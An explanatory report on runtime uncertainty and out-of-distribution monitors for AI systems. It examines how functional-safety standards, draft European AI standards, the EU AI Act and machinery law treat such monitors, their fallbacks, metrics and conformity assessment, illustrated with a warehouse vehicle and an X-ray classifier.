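# Runtime uncertainty monitoring in AI robustness and functional-safety standards

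## What a runtime monitor does and who writes standards for it

A runtime monitor checks an AI system's inputs, internal state or outputs during use and flags results that look unreliable. The system can then withhold its answer, hand the case to a person or stop a machine. Engineers add monitors because a neural network returns an answer for any input it receives. An X-ray classifier given a photograph of a bicycle will still produce a diagnosis. Tests before release measure how a model performs on inputs that resemble the test data. They do not reliably predict how it will perform on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ from the training and test data.

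A provider may also cite a monitor as part of how it meets Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires accuracy and robustness in high-risk systems. The conformity assessor, either the provider itself or an independent notified body, then has to decide whether the monitor works as claimed. Standards are the obvious source of criteria for that decision, but the standards on this subject are new, often unfinished, and vary in how binding they are.

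### One foggy image

Suppose a driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse. A neural network searches images from its forward-facing camera for people and gives each candidate a confidence between 0 and 1. The vehicle stops if the network finds a person in its path. The maker trained the network on images of dry, well-lit aisles. Those conditions, along with the speeds, layouts and work clothes the maker planned for, form the vehicle's domain of use, which is the described range of inputs and conditions the system is meant to handle.

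Somebody opens the cold store, and fog rolls into an aisle where a worker in a padded freezer suit is crouching. None of the training images showed a scene like this.

The numbers in this example are made up. In the next half-second, the network processes the camera image and detects nobody. Its best candidate for a person scores 0.03, so without the monitor the vehicle would drive on. Meanwhile, the monitor computes a novelty score for the same image, for instance by measuring how far the network's internal representation of it lies from those of the training images. Ordinary aisles score between 1 and 4, but this one scores 9. This is above the maker's threshold of 5, so the monitor flags the image. The control system then discards the network's result, cuts the drive and applies the brakes. The vehicle stays stopped until a member of staff has looked down the aisle and released it.

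The rule that discards an output once a score crosses a threshold is called a reject option. The system's next action is its fallback, which here is a protective stop. *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a workshop presentation by Egawa and Mariani (2022), describes a similar pattern in which a detector switches from the machine-learning component to a simpler back-up that engineers can build without AI. The back-up may be just a "fail-safe null action", which for a warehouse vehicle means standing still.

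With a threshold of 3, the vehicle stops in front of normal aisles and staff will soon look for a way to switch the monitor off, while with a threshold of 10 it drives into the fog. Suppose the vehicle processes 1,000 images, 950 ordinary and 50 OOD. The monitor flags 40 of the 50, a detection rate of 80%, and 19 of the 950, a false alarm rate of 2%. The system gives an output on the remaining 941 images, so its coverage is 94.1%. If the network is wrong on 8 of those 941, the selective risk, which is the error rate among outputs the system did not reject, is about 0.85%. An assessor can learn little from any one of these figures without the others.

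### Novelty and doubt

The network's output in the fog showed no uncertainty. Its top score was 0.03, which it might also return for an empty aisle. The problem was the unfamiliar input, and a monitor that checked only the network's confidence would have accepted the image.

A network can also be uncertain about a familiar scene. Suppose a coat hangs from the end of a rack twenty metres away in a dry, bright aisle. The training data contain hundreds of such scenes, some with coats and some with people standing still, so the novelty score is an ordinary 2. But at that distance only a few pixels separate a coat from a person. The picture doesn't contain enough information to tell which it is, and the network returns 0.5. A pure novelty detector would not flag this scene, so the useful signal comes from uncertainty quantification, the family of methods that attach a measure of doubt to a model's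 output.

Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. If someone repaints the warehouse floor, every image becomes unfamiliar, but the network may still detect every person. In that case, the monitor correctly flags the images as unfamiliar but triggers an unnecessary stop.

A monitor that measures novelty or doubt will not catch a confident error on a familiar image. For example, if the network misses a worker in an ordinary vest in an ordinary aisle, giving the worker a score of 0.04, neither the novelty score nor the doubt score rises. A better network or a second sensor might detect the worker. The claim that a monitor "detects unreliable outputs" therefore has to be split into more specific claims before anyone can test it.

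### Functional safety in plain terms

Safety engineers had terms for stops and failures long before neural networks. Most of these terms come from IEC 61508, the basic functional-safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on AI and functional safety, takes its definitions from that standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national edition of the report as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

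A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a loaded vehicle in motion. The hazardous event in this example is the vehicle's collision with a worker. A safety function, such as a protective stop, achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. A safe state is one in which the risk of harm is tolerable, though not necessarily zero. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety functions working correctly.

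Safety functions are only one part of reducing risk. TR 5469 repeats an order of priority for risk reduction: safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Making a vehicle so light and slow that a collision could not injure anyone would belong to the first step, and a warning sign to the last. Safety functions belong to the second step, and the report covers only that step.

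The discipline also distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. A random failure happens at an unpredictable time, as when a brake relay wears out. Engineers can estimate how often relays fail and fit a second one as a backup. A systematic failure has a definite cause and recurs whenever that cause does, until somebody changes the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. The network's failure to detect the worker in the fog is systematic. Every vehicle in the fleet with that network will miss that worker in that image, and a second copy of the network would too. The monitor helps only to the extent that it does not share the network's weakness. If frost on the lens causes both to fail on the same input, that is a common-cause failure.

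According to TR 5469, engineers in the field worried mainly about random hardware failures until software took over safety functions and shifted attention to systematic failures. Machine learning makes systematic failures harder to handle, because data shape a learned function's behaviour more than a written specification does. TR 5469 adds that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. This is probably part of the appeal of monitors, because safety engineers know how to examine a threshold and a brake. However, this advantage is limited because many monitors are also learned models.

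IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliably a safety function must work. A function that has to remove more risk needs a higher level. Each level sets a numerical range for the failure rate, and higher levels have stricter limits on failures and stricter requirements for the development process. The level applies to the whole safety function, from camera to brake, so "a SIL 2 monitor" is at best shorthand for a monitor used in a SIL 2 function.

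### What each kind of document can demand

Many kinds of document are called "standards", and the kind determines whether an assessor has anything to enforce. ISO/IEC (2021), part 2 of the directives that govern both organisations' work, sets out drafting rules that distinguish the international types. EU law adds the harmonised standard.

| Document | What it may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
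| Technical report (TR) | Information only | ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety and AI |
| Technical specification (TS) | Requirements, on a subject still in development or short of consensus | ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, functional safety and AI (in draft) |
| International Standard | Requirements, after full consensus and voting | ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems |
| European standard (EN) | Requirements, from a European standards organisation | EN 18274, competence of AI ethicists |
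| Harmonised standard | Requirements, written at the European Commission's request to support EU law | EN 18286, quality management under the AI Act |

The drafting rules bar a technical report (first row) from containing requirements, recommendations or permissions. A maker who advertises "compliance with TR 5469" therefore has no requirements to comply with, although an assessor can still use the report as a source of good questions.

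In a standard, the verb determines how binding a statement is. "The vehicle shall stop when the monitor raises a flag" is a requirement, and nobody who departs from it can claim conformance. Changing "shall" to "should" makes it a recommendation, which leaves other choices open. "May" gives permission, and "can" states only that something is possible. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, a German newsletter on occupational safety and standards, urge committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider dropping it.

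Even "shall" binds only those who claim to follow the standard. The European Union's regulation on standardisation defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", and under the ISO/IEC rules, too, obligations come from laws and contracts.

Those rules also require that requirements be objectively verifiable. They prohibit phrases such as "sufficiently strong", and a committee may not specify a product's reliability if no known test can check it in a reasonably short time. "The monitor shall reliably detect unfamiliar images" would therefore not be allowed. A committee could instead require the monitor to flag at least 95% of the images in a specified test set, but it would have to agree on which images to include, and "unfamiliar" has no natural boundary to guide that choice.

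Harmonised standards get their special weight from being cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the Commission reviews a finished standard and cites it if it reflects the law accurately. Citation gives systems that comply with the standard a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers, so authorities must prove that a system does not conform. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard published in support of the AI Act in July 2026, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The standard covers how a provider runs its organisation and does not measure whether a runtime monitor detects conditions such as fog.

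### From working draft to publication

A clause on monitors may seem settled in a draft and be removed within a year, so the stage of a text matters almost as much as its type. ISO/IEC (2026), part 1 of the same directives, describes how an International Standard is developed. A new project needs a two-thirds majority of the participating national bodies that vote, and a few of them must also supply experts. The experts write a working draft. A committee draft then goes to the national bodies for at least eight weeks of comment, though a committee can skip the committee draft stage.

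The enquiry draft then goes to a 12-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee may revise the text and submit it as the final draft for a six-week vote, when no further technical changes are allowed. A requirement ("shall") can therefore still become a recommendation ("should") after a successful enquiry vote, until the final draft goes out. The central office cancels projects that have not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one extension of up to a year. Technical specifications and technical reports have their own procedures.

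Catalogues show a standard's stage of development as a code. ISS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry from Serbia's standards institute, lists part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440 under code 30.60, dated 10 April 2026. ISO's *Stage codes* defines 30 as the committee stage and 30.60 as the close of the comment period. In April, then, the national bodies had just finished commenting on the text, which could still change.

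European draft standards, which carry the prefix "prEN", have run late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reported "exceptional" measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the drafts on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development.

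### The committees

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and the IEC's joint technical committee for information technology, does most of the international standards work on AI. In July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in progress. SC 42 developed TR 5469 and the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks.

SC 42, which works on AI, and the IEC's subcommittee SC 65A, which works on functional safety, run a joint working group called JWG 4. BSI, the British standards body, describes the group's purpose as bringing together experts from both fields. JWG 4 is also responsible for a project closely related to monitors, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. DIN, the German standards body, lists the project with the planned number ISO/IEC TS 25223 and a start date of August 2024. As a technical specification,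 it may contain requirements.

In Europe, the committee responsible for AI standards is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 with a Danish secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee adopts international standards where they are suitable and writes its own where European law or needs require them. It may need to write its own even when an international standard exists. ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management systems, but the European Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the AI Act requires, so it asked for what became EN 18286.

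The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC names ten areas, including risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but runtime monitoring is not one of them. An assessor looking for European provisions on monitors has to search under those headings.

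## What the AI Act lets an assessor ask for

European AI standards exist to support duties set by the AI Act, but an assessor can already ask for a lot based on the Act's own text. The Act does not cover all AI systems in the same way. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left AI in machinery, including the warehouse vehicle, mostly to machinery law. The Act applies more directly to a chest X-ray classifier sold as a medical device. If medical-device law requires an outside body to certify the classifier, the Act classes it as high-risk, and Article 15 will apply to it.

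### Article 15 permits a monitor

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full provision. High-risk systems "shall" reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Under paragraph 4, they "shall" also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings.

Article 15 permits a runtime monitor but does not require one. Under the article, technical redundancy is one way in which a provider "may" make a system robust, and a backup or a fail-safe plan can be part of it. An X-ray classifier that withholds its result and sends the image to a radiologist has a fail-safe plan in this sense. But the provision does not oblige anyone to build such a plan, and it does not mention the detector that would have to trigger it.

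Article 15 probably lets the provider choose how to make a system resilient but still requires it to show that the system is resilient. Suppose a classifier's training data contained only adults and a hospital submits a child's X-ray. A provider with no monitor has to explain what else protects the child. If it can't, the assessor can find that the system falls short of Article 15 without claiming that the Act requires a monitor. One could argue for a stricter reading, in which a classifier is not "as resilient as possible" if it lacks an inexpensive monitor that would stop it from reporting on images it cannot interpret. But this reading would turn every useful safeguard into an obligation, and the legislators chose "may" for this kind of safeguard.

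Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closest to describing a monitor (the text is reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site). Its example is a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries". Those boundaries look much like a domain of use. The recital also lists "unexpected situations" among the causes of harm, a phrase missing from Article 15. Recitals help lawyers interpret an article but create no duties. An assessor can therefore cite recital 75 to show that unfamiliar inputs are a robustness matter, but cannot fail a product for ignoring it.

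The term "redundancy" also needs careful reading, because a second copy of the same network shares its systematic failures. The Act's binding requirement is resilience, so the assessor should check whether the backup still works on inputs where the main network fails.

Article 15 mentions detection in binding text only in its paragraph on cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. A monitor that recognises fog may not recognise a printed pattern designed to fool the network, so a provider who cites one monitor for both purposes needs evidence for each. The assessor may never examine the claim about attacks, because the July amendment confirms that a system can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the EU's Cyber Resilience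 Act.

Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. It requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but not a monitor's detection or false alarm rates. Yet a monitor that rejects inputs changes what an accuracy figure means. Suppose a classifier is right on 97% of the images it accepts but rejects 30% of all images. Calling it "97% accurate" would mislead a hospital that expects a result for every patient. An assessor could reasonably infer that providers must declare coverage, the share of inputs accepted, alongside accuracy, although the article does not say so explicitly.

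### What the technical file has to contain

A provider's technical documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents, "as applicable to the relevant AI system". It never mentions runtime monitors, but several entries cover a monitor that a provider relies on to meet Article 15, because that monitor is part of the system.

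| Annex IV entry | What the file must contain | What an assessor could reasonably infer for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | Key design choices, their rationale and assumptions, and any trade-offs | Why the threshold is 5 and not 3 or 10 |
| 2(c) | How software components build on or feed into each other | Whether the monitor relies on the network's own internal layers |
| 2(g) | Test procedures, test data, robustness metrics and signed, dated reports | Detection and false alarm rates, with the images behind them |
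| 3 | Limits of performance, foreseeable unintended outcomes and, as appropriate, input specifications | The domain of use, and the kinds of input that the monitor misses |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit this system | Why a detection rate appears without coverage, if it does |
| 6 and 9 | Changes over the lifecycle, and the method for evaluating performance after sale | Past changes of threshold, and counts of flags in the field |

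A provider may dispute anything in the right-hand column. Entry 2(g) gives the assessor the strongest basis for a request because it covers "all test reports". If a provider tested its monitor on three sets of images and the monitor passed on only one, the provider must file the reports from all three tests.

Entry 2(d) requires the provider to describe, where relevant, how it cleaned the training data, for example by outlier detection. Images that the provider discarded as outliers are good test material for a monitor, because the network never learned from them and customers may still produce similar ones.

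Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, a medical-device maker keeps a single file for both the AI Act and the device rules. Small firms and, since July, somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may fill in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. A start-up's file may well lack detail on the points in the table, so the assessor may have to ask for more.

### Who assesses what

A system's purpose determines who assesses it, regardless of how good its monitor is. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the assessment routes, but its paragraph on regulated products still shows the wording from before July.

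Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI. Most of them, including hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the supply of water and gas, go through internal control, which means that the provider assesses itself. Annex VI, reprinted in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), describes the procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the high-risk requirements, and verifies that its design process and post-market monitoring match the documentation. (Post-market monitoring means collecting data on a product after sale and does not refer to runtime monitors as such.) Annex VI requires no new tests. An in-house assessor who doubts the runtime monitor has only the access and authority that the employer grants.

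Biometric systems such as remote face recognition are also in Annex III, but their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, for the high-risk requirements. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, a notified body must assess both the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII. EN 18286 covers quality management, not the requirements of Article 15, so a face-recognition provider will need a notified body until a standard on Article 15 gains harmonised status or the Commission adopts common specifications. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

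The X-ray classifier is assessed under product law. Section A of Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, and AI covered by them follows the assessment procedure of the relevant law. Where that procedure involves a notified body, the body also checks the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Before the European Union's amendment, the parts of Annex VII that applied to these assessments were mainly the powers over data, tests and models. The amendment added the assessment of the quality management system and the follow-up audits.

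Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. When the product includes high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Under the same paragraph, a manufacturer need not choose outside assessment "only because" the product includes high-risk AI as a safety component. An assessor should expect manufacturers to quote this line, but it preserves a choice that product law already offers without lifting the AI Act's condition.

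A medical-device body may know X-ray machines well but have little knowledge of novelty scores. Bodies notified under product laws may assess AI if they have passed checks on certain AI Act requirements, and they must apply for designation under the Act itself by 28 January 2028. Each designation lists codes for the technologies it covers. The code for AI that processes images and video is AIH 0204, so a provider can look up whether the body that will assess its monitor holds that code.

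### What a notified body can demand

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out a notified body's powers. Suppose the maker of the X-ray classifier states that its monitor flags 95% of unsuitable images. The body first examines the technical file. If its task requires it, the body also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely where appropriate. It can then count how many of the "unsuitable" test images were children's X-rays and how many were photographs of bicycles, which are far easier to flag.

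If they were nearly all bicycles, the body may require the provider to supply further evidence or run further tests. If the provider's tests still don't satisfy the body, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". This duty does not depend on any standard, so it is the best reply to a provider who objects that no standard calls for a test on children's X-rays. However, Annex VII does not define "adequate", so two competent bodies could choose different test images and reach different verdicts on the same monitor.

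The notified body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verification and made a reasoned request. For many monitors, testing with new images will be enough, so the request would fail. The body has a better case when the monitor reads the network's internal representation and may share a weakness with the network, because tests without access to the model can reveal shared failures but seldom explain them.

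A biometric system's certificate can include conditions for its validity, which the notified body could use to tie the certificate to the threshold it tested. The provider must also report any planned change that could affect compliance, which arguably includes raising the threshold because customers complain about rejected images. Medical-device law governs certificates and changes for the X-ray classifier.

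On both routes, the body carries out periodic audits, and the provider must give it access to the premises where the provider designs and tests the system. The body may also run additional tests during audits, but the wording limits these to systems with a certificate issued under Annex VII. It is unclear whether a body could use this power to retest a medical device.

A notified body can obtain a monitor's detection rate, but Annex VII sets no pass mark, so the body must judge for itself whether a rate of 95% is enough.

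### Working without a harmonised standard

A harmonised standard would settle many such disputes, though not always in the assessor's favour. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* grants the presumption of conformity "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a cited standard covered all of Article 15's robustness duty without mentioning monitors, a provider could follow it, build no monitor and still be presumed to conform.

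Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements, so its request has to cover Article 15. On robustness, the request follows the article closely and calls for specifications that take account of errors, faults and inconsistencies, and of the system's interactions with its environment. The committees are still drafting the standards and can decide whether these specifications include a monitor. Since July, the Commission has also had to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and a product law together.

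The European Commission can also write common specifications itself, under the conditions in *Article 41*. A missed deadline for the standards is one possible ground, but there must also be no cited standard that covers the requirements and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. That lack of prospect is hard to argue while the standards bodies keep reporting that they are nearly done. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they put more pressure on providers that don't follow them, who must justify that their solutions are at least equivalent. A common specification that included a monitor would therefore come close to making one compulsory.

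In the meantime, an assessor can work from Article 15 and the provider's technical documentation. Under Annex IV, a provider that has applied no harmonised standards must describe in detail how it meets the requirements and list the other standards and specifications it has used. That list can include TR 5469 and the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Using them gives the provider no presumption of conformity, but the assessor can see from the list which methods the provider says it followed, and the test reports should support that claim. The Commission is also to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15.

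### When the duties begin

Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union amended the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, citing late standards as one reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. The delay covers the requirements and the providers' obligations, but the articles on standards and assessment routes kept their original date of August 2026.

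The Commission could also narrow the duty before it starts. By 2 August 2027, it has to specify where it will limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 for Section A products because a product law already gives equivalent protection. The maker of the X-ray classifier will have to check whether those limits cover medical devices.

Many existing products will be entirely exempt. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the start date, later units of the same type and model remain exempt as long as the design does not change significantly. A private clinic could buy a new copy of a 2028 classifier in 2031, with a monitor that nobody has assessed against Article 15. Adding a better monitor might count as a significant change and trigger the full requirements, which gives the provider a reason to keep a poor one. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

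### The warehouse vehicle under machinery law

The July amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to products in that section, and Article 15 is not one of them. The vehicle's maker must instead follow the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a legislative update from AREA (2026), a trade association of refrigeration contractors.

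The Machinery Regulation separately requires a notified body to assess safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. This applies even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. The term "self-evolving" is open to interpretation. A person detector that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but one whose parameters the manufacturer froze before delivery may not. The assessor has to decide early whether the detector and the monitor each qualify.

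The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, and its provisions on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reports. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They do not have to reflect Article 43 or Annex VII, so the powers to inspect training data and run independent tests will not carry over automatically. A notified body that wants to test the vehicle with its own foggy images will need a legal basis for this in machinery law.

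Until there are harmonised AI standards for machinery, those cited under the AI Act will create a presumption of conformity for vehicles too. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes in its article *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that no such machinery standards are available yet and that the regulation's essential safety requirements apply regardless.

The monitor itself may also be regulated. Under the amended AI Act, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, and this definition still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk. A maker who presents the monitor as protection for workers has given it that purpose. If the monitor is a learned model, the maker should expect to produce the same kind of evidence for it as for the network it checks.

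## What the European drafts say about monitors and fallback

The European robustness standard is the one most likely to cover runtime monitors, but it has no public draft. Since March 2026, JTC 21 has released several related drafts for public comment. They cover how a system logs its flags, how it hands over to a person and how a provider shows that a safeguard works. An assessor can't fail a product against a draft, but these drafts give a fair idea of the evidence providers will have to produce.

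### Where robustness went

JTC 21 began work on a single document in March 2024. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry, describes it as a set of "high-level horizontal requirements", or requirements for AI systems in every sector. The committee later split the document into two parts. Part 1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2, which DIN dates from May 2025, covers accuracy and robustness. The Serbian institute ISS records a comment period on Part 2 that closed on 6 January 2026, so national bodies probably saw an early text of it.

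The committee then divided the series again, and the numbers changed their meaning.

| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject now | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Public since May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency (earlier: accuracy and robustness) | Edition dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Public since August 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | None listed |
| 5 | Robustness | None listed |

DIN lists 4 August 2026 as the start date of the robustness project. Its August entry for Part 5 has a project number and a contact person but no abstract or draft, and no public draft seems to have appeared since. Nobody outside the committee can therefore tell whether Part 5 will require a monitor, offer one as an option or leave monitors out, or whether it will define an unfamiliar input or ask for a detection rate. No assessor can check a provider's claim that its monitor is "ready for the coming robustness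 standard".

The secrecy of European drafting has drawn official criticism. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the matter with the Commission on 27 November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The renumbering has left some cross-references wrong. The draft on computer vision, prEN 18281, mentions robustness "as defined in prEN 18229-2", a part that now deals with transparency. The risk management draft cites Part 1 by its old title, which lists all three of its former subjects. A robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also names Part 2 as the text to watch. If a technical file cites "prEN 18229-2" for robustness, the assessor should ask the provider for the date of the version it used.

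Separating accuracy from robustness could also cause problems for systems that can reject inputs, because their accuracy means little without their coverage, the share of inputs they answer. If Part 4 treats accuracy as a property of the results a system gives, and Part 5 treats rejection as a safety measure, providers may not have to report accuracy and coverage together under either part.

### Are flags and rejections recorded?

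CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 1, says that an AI system "shall" be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. The draft defines an event as any change of state. Its examples include an alarm from a connected device and a change in the accuracy of predictions. A flag and a rejected output both fit this definition.

That doesn't yet make logging flags and rejections compulsory. Later clauses require the provider to work out which events to record. Their headings name events that help to analyse hazardous situations, support post-market monitoring, or help the deployer (the hospital or warehouse operator) to watch the system. No heading mentions flags or rejections. An assessor could reasonably infer that flags belong in the log whenever the provider relies on the monitor for safety, because investigators could hardly analyse a collision without them.

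A note to the definition adds that an expected change that does not occur is also an event. If the monitor flags the foggy image but the vehicle drives on, the failure to stop is an event, and it points to a fault in the fallback, not the monitor.

A missed flag is harder to trace. If the system logs only flags, an image that scored 4.8 against a threshold of 5 leaves no record, so an investigator needs the novelty score of every image to see how close the monitor came to raising a flag. The draft doesn't appear to require logging these scores, but an assessor who wants them can cite its definition of traceability. Under that definition, the logs have to let an authority or the provider verify that the system was working "within the boundaries of its intended purpose". For a vehicle in fog, the novelty score is the best evidence of whether it was.

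The provider must also match the level of traceability to the possible harm. The first question in a table in the draft is whether any identified harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until somebody could identify the harm and attribute it. A tumour that an X-ray classifier missed may take years to show, so the provider could have to keep the log of a confident wrong answer for that long.

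### Handing over to a person

Part 3 comes closest to addressing fallback. The contents page of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides human oversight into review after the event, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. An X-ray classifier that sends flagged images to a radiologist uses the alert-triggered kind. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not how strict its clauses are.

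One clause deals with the "reaction timeframe" and another with cases in which a person cannot technically intervene in real time. The warehouse vehicle is one of these cases. At 2 metres per second, it travels 4 metres in the two seconds a supervisor takes to notice an alert and press a button. The vehicle therefore has to stop by itself, and the supervisor decides when it may move again. A radiologist may have hours, so a handover without any automatic action can work. Whenever a provider names a person as the fallback, an assessor should ask how long that person has to respond and how the provider measured that time.

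Another clause covers "overload and conflict". If a hospital takes 400 chest X-rays a day and the classifier rejects 30% of them, radiologists have to read 120 images without its help. If they don't have the time, the hospital will press for a higher threshold or the images will wait. In either case the fallback fails, even if the monitor has an excellent detection rate.

The contents page lists testing for automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Monitors can make this worse. A radiologist who sees the system flag difficult images may assume the unflagged results are correct and read those images less carefully. Some of them will be familiar kinds of image that the system misread with confidence, which a monitor cannot catch. A useful test would therefore include some wrong results without flags.

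The draft lists four ways for a designated person to intervene: disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and moving the system to a safe state. Because the safe-state clause is listed among the functions for people, it may cover only an emergency stop that somebody presses, and not one triggered by a monitor. An assessor can check the clause's wording in the draft, which DIN sells from €105.20. The German comment period ended on 7 October 2026.

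Another heading concerns limits on residual risk when the deployer carries out the oversight. This matters for providers who write in the instructions that "a qualified person must check rejected results" and then assume the risk is dealt with.

### The monitor as a risk control

Under CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft prEN 18228, a monitor that a provider uses to reduce a risk would count as a risk control measure. The draft has clauses on the order in which providers should choose such measures, on verifying them and on judging the remaining risk. Its scope includes monitoring the controls' effectiveness throughout the life cycle, so a detection rate from one laboratory test before release would not be enough. For example, if a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the share of flagged images jumps from 2% to 15%, the provider's process should detect the change.

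The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. The maker of the X-ray classifier, for instance, would have to state how often a child's X-ray may pass the monitor unflagged, and give reasons. The assessor can then examine separately whether the monitor meets the criterion and whether the criterion is adequate. An annex covers the evidence behind such criteria.

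The introduction adds that the provider takes account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If most competing classifiers had a monitor, a provider whose classifier lacked one would need to give more justification for leaving it out. This is an inference from introductory text, so it can be grounds for questioning the provider but not for a finding of non-conformity.

EN 18286, the finished standard on quality management, is useful here mainly for its definitions. In CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft of October 2025, verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements. Validation also means confirming that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. Makers often present verification as proof of validation. A report that the monitor flagged 95% of an agreed test set is verification. To validate the monitor, the provider must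 show that 95% on that test set is adequate for, say, a hospital that treats children.

The same draft defines monitoring as repeatedly determining the status of a system, process or activity. An annual review would satisfy that definition, so a provider that "monitors its AI system in line with EN 18286" may have no runtime monitor. The committee changed the text after the enquiry. For example, the scope CEN-CENELEC gives for the final version is aimed mainly at providers of high-risk systems, unlike the draft's. An assessor should therefore take definitions from the published edition.

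The quality management standard also came out before the standards it depends on. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the Commission's request required this standard to align with those on risk management, logging, human oversight and robustness. A provider can thus have a quality system that meets a harmonised standard before the robustness standard is available.

### Measuring a monitor and attacking it

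The computer vision draft, prEN 18281, is the most concrete of the texts. CEN-CENELEC's contents page lists 39 entries for metrics, from precision and recall to measures for tracking moving objects. None is named as a metric for OOD detection, coverage or selective risk.

An assessor can still use some of them by treating the monitor as a classifier that sorts images into "familiar" and "unfamiliar". Recall is then the detection rate, and precision is the share of flags that were justified. In the earlier example of 1,000 warehouse images, the monitor raised 59 flags and 40 were correct, so its precision was 68%.

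The draft also includes expected calibration error, which measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The evaluator groups results by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier gives 800 results with an average confidence of 95% and gets 94% of them right, and gives another 200 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 50% right. The gaps are 1 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 points.

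A low calibration error is weak evidence that a reject option works, though providers may offer it as such. A classifier that assigns 90% confidence to every image and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of zero. No confidence threshold could separate its mistakes from its correct answers, so a reject option would be useless.

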